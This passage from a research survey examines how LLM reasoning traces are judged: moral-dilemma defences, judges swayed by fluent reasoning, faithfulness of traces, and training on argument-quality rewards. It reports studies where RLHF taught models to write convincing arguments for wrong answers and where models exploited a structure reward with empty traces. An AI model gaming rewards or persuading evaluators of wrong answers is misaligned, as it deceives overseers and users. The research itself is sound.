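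In the third phase, the model answers the questions separately for each text. If asked whether the deer might recover, it could reply that an animal too badly hurt to leave the road will not survive in a forest, or that the deer might recover and the driver could perhaps call someone.

In the fourth phase, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score every answer from 1 (criterion not met) to 3 (fully met) on acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. They then score the whole defence on the same criteria and on commitment stability, meaning whether the model being questioned keeps to its position. The hedged reply about the deer would probably lose marks for sufficiency because the hedging weakens the case for killing the deer.

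The marks therefore measure how well the model answers questions about a trace, which may differ from how good the trace is. A trace with a large gap can still score well if the model fills the gap when asked about it.

The judges scored 3,389 defences, which gives 6,778 sets of marks. GPT-5.4 contributed only justifications, because its reasoning is available only in encrypted form.

### Results by criterion

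Henselmans and colleagues rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1. These are the lowest and highest averages for any model, with its reasoning and justification counted separately:

| Criterion | Individual answers | Whole defence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 0.72–0.98 | 0.68–0.99 |
| Relevance | 0.95–0.99 | 0.77–1.00 |
| Sufficiency | 0.44–0.76 | 0.21–0.61 |

A defence fails on a criterion if it gets the lowest mark. The failure rate on relevance was below 0.5% for every model, so this criterion barely distinguished one defence from another. Failures on acceptability were also rare. Nearly all the failures concerned sufficiency, either in individual answers or in the defence as a whole.

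A failure occurred in 18.2% of the sets of marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time and Llama 3.3 failed 50.6% of the time, and together they accounted for two thirds of the failures. The other seven models failed about 8% of the time. Yet Claude had the same average score (0.79) as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which failed only 4.3% of the time. The ranking of the models therefore depends heavily on whether they are compared by failure rate or average score.

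The researchers take the generally high scores as evidence that models do more than imitate the surface of moral reasoning, since an imitation should fail under questioning. This evidence is weak because the critical questions are standard, so a model that had learned what good answers look like would also do well.

Weak defences were about as long as strong ones, with a median of 738 words for those with low sufficiency marks on individual answers and 767 for those with high marks. Weak defences contained more words such as "might", "could" and "perhaps". At the published rates, a 740-word defence would contain about ten of these words if its marks were low, and six or seven otherwise. Phrases of personal doubt, such as "I think" or "unclear", appeared in 34% of the defences that failed on overall sufficiency and 18% of the rest. The judges found that a model had contradicted or abandoned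 its argument in only 2.1% of cases.

Differences between models could explain part of the link with hedging. Claude accounted for about half of the failures on overall sufficiency and expressed personal doubt twice as often as the other models. Harder dilemmas might also produce more hedging and weaker grounds. The analysis pooled all the defences, so it can't separate these explanations.

### How far the judges agreed

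The two judges agreed about failure on 89.6% of the defences. Much of this agreement could occur by chance, because most defences passed. If both judges fail 18.2% of defences, chance agreement is

$$p_e = 0.182^2 + 0.818^2 \approx 0.70,$$

and kappa is about (0.896 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 0.65. This is only a rough estimate. The judges may have failed defences at different rates, and the 89.6% also takes in commitment stability, which the 18.2% leaves out.

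The judges agreed less often where most of the failures occurred. They disagreed on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, and the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.4 for each. A human reviewer settled the disagreements, but that can't correct a mistake that both judges made.

The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude, were also among the models tested. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.89, and Claude had the most failures. Neither result looks like simple favouritism, since GPT-5.4 failed Claude about as often as Claude failed itself, and the judges disagreed on only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's defences.

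### Reasoning compared with stated justification

Models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications. On individual answers, the average advantage was 0.035 for acceptability and 0.027 for sufficiency. One step on the three-point scale is 0.5, so these advantages equal raising between five and seven of every 100 scores by one step.

Henselmans and colleagues write that the advantage held for every model on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, but their detailed scores contain other exceptions. On overall sufficiency, for example, GLM 5.1 averaged 0.54 for its reasoning and 0.55 for its justification.

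The researchers suggest that models list trade-offs and possible failures while reasoning, then leave them out of the polished justification they give the user. But the set-up also favoured the reasoning. A model usually can't see its earlier hidden reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back into the conversation. The model could read both texts when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending its justification. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation. They could test it by pasting the justification back in the same way.

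For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "reasoning" was a summary generated by the provider, which may not match the original trace. Llama often didn't follow the required format, in which case its whole response counted as reasoning. The questions could also differ between the reasoning and the justification. In the deer example, up to 16 would apply to the reasoning and three to the justification.

The judge assigned different schemes to the reasoning and the justification in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme in both, at 72% of reasoning texts and 67% of justifications. Argument from consequences rose from about 8% of reasoning texts to 16% of justifications. The researchers call this "rhetorical recoding" and suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text.

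Some of these differences may be labelling errors. Claude alone assigned the schemes, and the study reports no repeat labelling. If Claude mislabelled one text in ten at random, two texts with the same scheme would get different labels up to 19% of the time. Random errors wouldn't double the share of arguments from consequences, but overlap between the schemes might. Value-based practical reasoning includes a premise about the action's consequences. Claude could label a short justification that keeps this premise but omits the value as an argument from consequences, even if the model's reason hasn't changed.

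An earlier study, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), found a similar shift using 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. When models reasoned before deciding, the share of reasons about consequences exceeded the share about duties by 5 percentage points. When they decided first and explained afterwards, the difference was 23 points. However, these were separate prompts, and models chose to save the larger group more often when they reasoned first, so the two sets of reasons were partly for different decisions.

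### Which text reflects the computation?

If the reasoning appeals to a value and the justification appeals to consequences, at least one of them probably doesn't fully explain why the model chose its verdict. The difference doesn't show which one, and both could be wrong. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text is important for producing the answer but doesn't faithfully explain the computation.

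The theory behind the questioning does not address this issue. Macagno and Walton distinguish commitments, the statements an arguer has publicly accepted, from internal beliefs and desires. They work with commitments because other people can identify them from what the arguer said. Questioning a model likewise shows which claims it will maintain. But the model writes its answers after the verdict, so even an excellent defence may rely on reasons that played no part in producing the verdict.

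Samway and colleagues found that, across models, reasons given before a decision correlated more strongly with how often the model saved the larger group than reasons given afterwards did. They suggest that the earlier reasons are more faithful, but accept that the correlations can't establish causation.

Planting a cause allows a more informative comparison. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, broke down the hint experiments from *Lie to Me* case by case. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in these places:

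| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning thus usually included more about the hint, but the counts are approximate because keywords such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons. A similar test could add a cue to a moral dilemma, as Du and colleagues did with their anecdotes, and check which of the two texts mentions the cue when the verdict changes.

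### Hedging and honest uncertainty

The dilemmas are ambiguous by design, so an honest defence should often contain some doubt. A driver who isn't a vet can't be sure that the deer won't recover. If the defence includes this doubt, it gives less reason for killing the deer, so a lower mark for sufficiency is fair. But a defence that called the deer's death certain might score higher for sufficiency. The judges should then mark it down for acceptability, if they notice the false certainty.

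Henselmans and colleagues reply that models could have given a conditional verdict from the start, such as killing the deer only if it clearly can't recover. Scores fell when models first added qualifications under questioning, usually without withdrawing their original claim. The researchers interpret this as evasion rather than principled concession. But they accept that the rubric records only that a claim has narrowed, not whether the narrowing was justified. Low scores therefore can't show that a model was being evasive. A search for phrases of open concession, such as "you're right", didn't settle the matter, because 96.7% of defences contained none.

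The failure rate excludes commitment stability because changing one's position can be reasonable. But commitment stability had a correlation of 0.49 with overall sufficiency, so models that softened their positions still tended to lose marks. Some of that correlation may arise because the same judge marked every criterion, so a general impression of the defence could have affected all the marks.

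A judge may also penalize an answer for expressing doubt, even when the content is the same. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in plain wording and 73.7% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". Human judges' accuracy barely changed in a smaller test. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do better. Adding such phrases to strong moral defences and scoring them again would show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have the same bias.

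Counting failures is a crude measure for dilemmas, because a reason for killing the deer can keep some of its weight after a good objection. In *Deliberative Rhetoric*, Kock (2017) rejects the idea that someone arguing about what to do either carries a burden of proof or doesn't.

Henselmans and colleagues propose giving the model a role in a realistic situation and letting the people affected by its decision accept or reject its concessions. This would suit a dispute between a doctor and a patient better than it would suit the case of the deer. The result would also depend on what people accept, and they may accept a concession because the model worded it well.

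## How well-written reasoning sways judges

If ratings depend on how persuasive the reasoning sounds, judges should be more likely to accept an answer when they see the reasoning behind it, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers can test this by showing judges the same answers with and without the reasoning.

Let $a_R$ be the share of right answers that a judge accepts, and $a_W$ the share of wrong answers that the same judge accepts. The difference

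$$D = a_R - a_W$$

is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Reasoning that works as evidence should raise $D$. Reasoning that only persuades will raise both shares and leave $D$ the same or lower.

### Ten judges with and without the reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) ran this test with ten language models as judges. The answers came from three Qwen3 models and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. The questions came from two datasets that test factual knowledge, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and two that test mathematics, GSM8K and MATH500. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure an answer was right and "uncertain" if not. They couldn't write out their own reasoning first, which may have made them easier to mislead.

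The study reports a judge's pass rate, which is the share of all answers it accepts, and its alignment, which is the share of its verdicts that match the answer key. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, then

$$\text{pass rate} = p\,a_R + (1-p)\,a_W, \qquad \text{alignment} = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W).$$

It also reports wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers, and dividing that figure by $1-p$ gives $a_W$.

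Qwen3-8B got 23.2% of the Natural Questions right. When the same model judged these answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 43.0% to 18.8%, and its alignment rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. The published figures also give separate results for right and wrong answers:

| Judge | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | $D$ |
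|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 0.36 → 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can sometimes use it as evidence. The table clearly shows that weak judges are misled. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B had to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It placed the song on the wrong album, then reasoned coherently to the wrong woman. As with the misread notebook trace, a reader without outside knowledge would have no reason to object.

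The second half is doubtful. Claude rejected more wrong answers after seeing the reasoning, but it also rejected many more right ones, and its $D$ fell. Its alignment rose because most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers overall raised its score. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8%, slightly more than Claude did without the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only one of the ten judges whose $D$ rose on this dataset.

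GSM8K had the opposite imbalance, with 94.0% of the answers right. Qwen3-8B's alignment as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, but it was then accepting 99.0% of the answers. A smaller test avoided the imbalance by using 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH500. Five of the six judges did worse with the reasoning, including GPT-4o, which fell from 95.7% to 90.0%.

### Reasoning from a stronger model

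Even the best judges did badly when given reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly. With the reasoning, Claude's alignment fell from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 12% to 63% for Claude and from 17% to 87% for GPT-4o.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong. That fits the persuasion hypothesis, but they didn't rate the reasoning, so some other difference between the generators could be responsible.

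Claude judged DeepSeek's answers to the school math problems in GSM8K better when it saw the reasoning. It accepted 88% of the right answers, up from 57%, and 6 of the 22 wrong ones, up from 3. This may be because a judge can check arithmetic by redoing it, but checking who appeared in a music video requires knowledge that the reasoning may not supply. However, there were only 22 wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted 16 of them with the reasoning, up from 5 without it.

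### Irrelevant sentences and false ones

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four sentences of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. One stated that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions they made some of these sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table gives the share of answers each judge accepted:

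| Judge | Original reasoning | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | One sentence false, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The true sentences make the text less relevant, and relevance is part of cogency. The paper describes them as a test of fluency, but they read smoothly. Adding a few remarks about the Sun and Mount Everest took DeepSeek from accepting about a quarter of the answers to accepting almost none. The answers and the rest of the reasoning stayed the same, and 44.8% of the answers were right.

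Making one sentence false changed acceptance by only a few points more, and adding more falsehoods had no consistent effect. Nothing in the reasoning depended on these sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how judges treat a false premise that the reasoning relies on.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive language raised LLM judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions.

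### Detail that makes judges suspicious

More elaborate reasoning doesn't always make a judge more accepting. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. One user wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The wrong recommendation was an expensive restaurant, and the evidence always included a review that complained about the price. The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had checked its choice, from no account to a long one claiming that the assistant had verified the requirement the restaurant failed.

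The judges still caught the errors when they saw the false claims. They rejected 100% of the wrong recommendations when they saw the longest account, compared with 99.3% when they saw none. But longer accounts made some judges reject more of the correct recommendations. The share rejected rose from 58% to 96% for the most affected model and barely changed for two Claude models. In many of the mistaken rejections, the judges cited reviews that weren't labelled with the restaurant they described. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

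The study separates a judge's sensitivity from its threshold for rejecting an answer. In the notation used here, sensitivity is

$$d' = z(a_R) - z(a_W),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. Claude's sensitivity in the Natural Questions test, calculated this way, fell from 1.88 to 1.59. It had become stricter without becoming more discerning.

A judge's belief about the answer can also change how it evaluates the steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, eight language models looked for errors in the physics traces. When the prompt included the true answer, the share of wrong-answer traces they flagged rose by 30 percentage points, but they did not clearly improve on traces that reached the right answer despite an error.

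The researchers then gave seven of the models false reference answers. When the false reference matched a flawed trace's wrong answer, the share of flawed traces that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no reference. When the false reference contradicted a sound trace, the share of sound traces they flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. These results strengthen the objection to the labels in Nyandwi and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o had the answer before it assessed the reasoning.

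### What people accept

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. ChatGPT had written explanations for both a right and a wrong answer to each question. When an explanation had no links to sources, participants rated how well it justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

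This comes close to the missing study of blind ratings. The raters had no answer key, and the comparison covered right and wrong answers to the same set of questions. But they gave one overall rating instead of scoring each criterion separately, and they read short explanations written on request. A trace that goes wrong on its own may contain more signs of error.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used real traces from DeepSeek-R1. They recruited high-school graduates, who had studied the subjects but would struggle with the entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each of five groups of 25 people judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct verdicts. One group saw only the answers, and the others saw one kind of explanation as well:

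| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted, without → with | Wrong answers accepted, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Full reasoning trace (Palod and colleagues) | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% |
| Summary of the trace (Palod and colleagues) | 60% → 66% | 54% → 51% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards (Palod and colleagues) | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
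| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace and people who saw a two-sided explanation both judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only answers. $D$ was 0.21 in both groups, up from 0.06 with answers only. These results don't support the paper's claims that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, and the study is too small to rank the formats.

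Its ratings of individual traces are more revealing. People found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. They accepted 87% of those answers and 36% of the others. The published rates imply that the answers were actually right 55% and 44% of the time. If $G$ means that a reader finds a trace helpful, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the answer is right:

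$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid G)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid G)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(G\mid\text{right})}{P(G\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

Readers found 62% of the traces with right answers helpful and 51% of those with wrong answers, so finding a trace helpful should have multiplied the odds that its answer was right by only about 1.2. Readers treated it as much stronger evidence. Even the small difference in accuracy, 55% for traces they found helpful and 44% for the rest, could be due to chance.

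Explanations also raised people's confidence. In Kim and colleagues' study, confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7 when the AI was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and let them revise their answers twice, first after seeing the AI's answer and then after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

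Seeing an AI's reasoning can make people more likely to agree with it even when they have important information that the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted hiring decisions with the help of an AI. At first, the people and the AI had the same information. Later, the people also learned how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this information. In that phase, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The length of the reasoning made little difference, although raters of debate arguments seem to favour longer texts.

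The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 points when people saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points when they saw the extensive version. The researchers conclude that the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew. But the reasoning also raised accuracy modestly in the first phase, so the gain may be smaller partly because people who saw it started with higher accuracy.

### Flaws that readers notice

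Readers do respond to some flaws. Three of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' study contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

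Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral scenario, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted flaw. People reported an error in 69% of the traces with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of the sound traces. Six language models also had the most trouble with missing steps, as did the judges in Mittal and Arike's tests.

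Park and colleagues also changed the tone of the traces by replacing words like "might" with words like "definitely". This comes closest to changing a trace's style without changing its claims. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged traces and 40.5% of the confident ones, but confident wording didn't raise their trust in the system or their agreement with its verdict. These rates appear to include sound traces, since they are too low to come from flawed traces alone. A confident tone may therefore make readers less suspicious in general, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

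### Solving a problem and checking a solution

A trace may help readers mainly when they can't solve the problem themselves. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they knew the answer judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without any explanation, but only 63.6% with a trace. Those who couldn't solve the problem improved from 46.7% to 58.9% with the trace. These groups were small and people sorted themselves into them, so the figures are only suggestive.

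Whether readers can check the reasoning may matter more. Cohen and colleagues ran a second test with 80 people and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also read its explanations got 72.5%, more than the AI alone. The explanations worked as evidence, helping people follow more of the AI's right answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and correct more of its wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%).

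An LSAT question gives readers nearly everything they need to test an explanation, even one they couldn't have produced themselves. Factual questions usually lack that information, which may be why readers in Kim and colleagues' study rated right and wrong explanations alike. When the AI's responses also linked to sources, ratings were slightly higher for right answers (5.99) than for wrong ones (5.44). This account fits the visual puzzles less well, because people could compare the explanation with the picture but gained nothing from it. The puzzles and the LSAT questions also used different AI models, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

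Expertise doesn't guarantee a careful check. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of cases where the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to check school mathematics that they should have found easy. Those who read the reasoning as ordinary text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so rejecting all of them would have been right 90% of the time.

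Other students saw the same steps as a diagram, with colours that linked each number to its place in the question. They gave the right verdict 85.6% of the time and found the faulty step in 85.2% of cases, compared with 66.1% for ordinary text. Presentation that makes the steps easier to check can therefore help readers judge reasoning.

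## What happens when argument quality becomes a training reward

A rating of argument quality can predict correctness in the traces a model ordinarily writes, but stop predicting it once the model is trained to raise that rating. This can happen because training changes which traces the model writes.

Most of the work on this question uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a reward function scores each one, and a training update makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. This is the same kind of selection as picking the best-rated of several answers, but repeated over hundreds of steps.

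### Selecting on content plus style

Suppose that a judge's score for a trace is the sum of its content $c$ and its style $s$, which vary independently. If training favours high scores, content and style each rise in proportion to how much they vary. With normal distributions, content's share of any rise in the average score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(s)}.$$

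Early in training, the model solves some problems and botches others, so content varies a lot. Once it solves nearly everything it can, its attempts differ mainly in style. Here the average score rises by 5 points in each of three stages:

| Stage | Variance of content | Variance of style | Rise in content | Rise in style | Correlation between score and content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
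| Second | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Third | 0.25 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.45 |

A researcher who tested the score before training would have found a correlation of 0.89 and had no warning that the score would become a worse guide. It did so because the traces no longer differ much in content, not because the judge changed.

Content never falls in this example, but it can fall when a model improves style at its expense, for instance by padding a sound solution with extra claims, some of them false. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that training a model too long against a learned reward lowered its score on a more trustworthy one.

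Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe a further problem in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. A learned reward model was trained on a limited set of texts, and the model being trained with its scores is pushed towards texts unlike any of them. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and even a small change of wording can shift its score considerably.

### Training on human approval

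Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with real readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on rewards that imitated human judgements, then had people judge the models' outputs. In the question-answering task, people had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer about a long passage was right, given the model's argument for it. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to test a program.

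| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, and readers noticed. After training, these arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Contradictions are among the few flaws that readers reliably catch, so training had removed the flaws that helped readers recognize wrong answers.

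When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The persuasiveness therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning as such.

### Rewarding the structure of an argument

In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang used their Toulmin-based structure score as a reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The full reward was

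$$R = 2 \times \text{correct} + \text{structure} + \text{length},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The length term rises from 0.13 for a single sentence to 0.92 for forty, and never reaches 1. The model trained on school word problems from GSM8K, and the researchers also tested it on the science questions of ARC-Challenge:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
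| None | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Accuracy and length rewards | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Structure, accuracy and length rewards | 84.69% | 59.90% |

The structure reward added 6.8 points on GSM8K, more than the choice of test questions would explain. The 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge could be due to chance.

In preliminary runs without the accuracy reward, when Kim and Yang rewarded structure alone, the traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. This is unsurprising, because the scoring formula gives a claim followed by one sentence of backing the maximum score of 1. "The total is £18. A half-price item costs half as much" would score 1 if the classifier labelled the first sentence a claim and the second backing. By comparison, no benchmark in their main study had an average score above 0.78. When they rewarded structure and length together, the model wrote long, well-structured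 reasoning that was factually irrelevant.

Adding the accuracy reward helped so much because of its weight. The structure and length rewards always total less than 2, so a right answer with the worst possible trace still scores higher than a wrong answer with the best one. The structure reward could only affect the ranking of answers that were both right or both wrong. It still favoured well-structured wrong answers when all four of the model's attempts at a question failed, but that should have been fairly uncommon on a benchmark where the model started at 75%.

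The results from one small model show that a structure score is easy to exploit, and that rewarding it needn't hurt accuracy if correctness always comes first. They don't show that better arguments produced the better answers. The abstract compares the result with "accuracy-only baselines", but the comparison run also rewarded length, and the paper gives no result for accuracy alone. The length reward matters because the training algorithm divides each group's rewards by their spread. If all four attempts in a group were right, a tiny difference in length counted as much as a difference in correctness would have, which may have lowered the comparison run's accuracy.

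A useful control would reward the same score computed from shuffled labels. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not have come from argument structure. Kim and Yang had also tuned the score on benchmarks that included GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. They report no repeat runs and no check on whether the new traces were more valid or more faithful.

### Training on answers alone

The usual alternative is to reward only the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzles, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and measured two properties of the reasoning traces.

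**Causal importance of reasoning (CIR)** measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token $k$ and find the probability $p_k$ that the model gives its final answer at that point. They compare this with the probability $p_T$ after the whole trace:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near 0 means that the model's answer was already settled before it wrote any reasoning.

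**Sufficiency of reasoning (SR)** measures whether the trace indicates an answer without the question. The researchers delete the stated answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini for the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of traces for which the two replies match. SR doesn't test whether the reasons are true, so it is looser than sufficiency in Johnson and Blair's sense.

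Training on answers improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Larger accuracy gains were associated with larger SR gains (rank correlation 0.57) but had no clear relation to CIR (0.17).

Many of the scores were probably low because the model didn't need to reason on those tasks. Where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 points better on average than one that reasoned. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned did 18 points better. So the traces tended to matter where the model needed them, as in the earlier comparisons of easy and hard questions.

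CIR has a flaw that could become serious if CIR were used as a training reward. A trace full of filler that ends with a guess can score well, because the probability of the final answer stays low until the last line. The muddled notebook trace might score well for this reason. SR offers some protection, since that trace leads to £22 when its last line is removed.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, for eight tasks where CIR and SR were both close to zero, they trained the model to imitate a few traces by a stronger model, o3-mini, and then rewarded answers as before. CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65 with 64 traces, whereas both fell below 0.1 without any. Accuracy ended at roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces, compared with about 30% without any.

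The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Each measure rose when rewarded, as expected. More informatively, rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, the researchers removed such copies before scoring, and some gain in SR remained.

### Rewarding consistency

In law and medicine, much of the available training data consists of multiple-choice exam questions. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang et al., 2025) found that training a model on the answers to legal questions raised its accuracy, but also increased the share of responses in which the reasoning supported a different choice from the final answer, from 7% to 31%.

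The remedy was a consistency reward. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model reads only the reasoning, lists the options the reasoning supports, and compares that list with the final answer. The model needs no legal knowledge because it only has to recognize statements such as "option B is invalid". A response loses reward if the list and the answer don't match or if the reasoning contains no clear verdicts.

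The method also reuses easy questions by recombining their options into harder ones. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| | Legal: consistent | Legal: right | Medical: consistent | Medical: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.3% | 29.3% | 88.7% | 49.4% |
| Answer reward only | 69.3% | 58.5% | 81.3% | 63.6% |
| CLARITY | 94.1% | 56.4% | 89.5% | 66.2% |

The abstract reports a 7.5% gain in "final accuracy", which counts only answers that are both right and consistent. The share of right answers, averaged over the two fields, rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%. Legal and medical experts rated 50 responses in each field an average of 0.1 to 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale after CLARITY.

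The published legal counts also show the selection argument at work:

| | Right when consistent | Right when inconsistent | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 951 of 1,464 (65.0%) | 285 of 650 (43.8%) | 58.5% |
| CLARITY | 1,150 of 1,990 (57.8%) | 42 of 124 (33.9%) | 56.4% |

After ordinary training, consistent responses were 6.5 points more likely to be correct than responses overall. After CLARITY, the difference was only 1.4 points, because nearly every response was consistent. The correlation between consistency and correctness fell from 0.20 to 0.11. As Lin and colleagues intended, the reasoning almost never supported a different answer from the one given, but consistency became a weaker sign of correctness.

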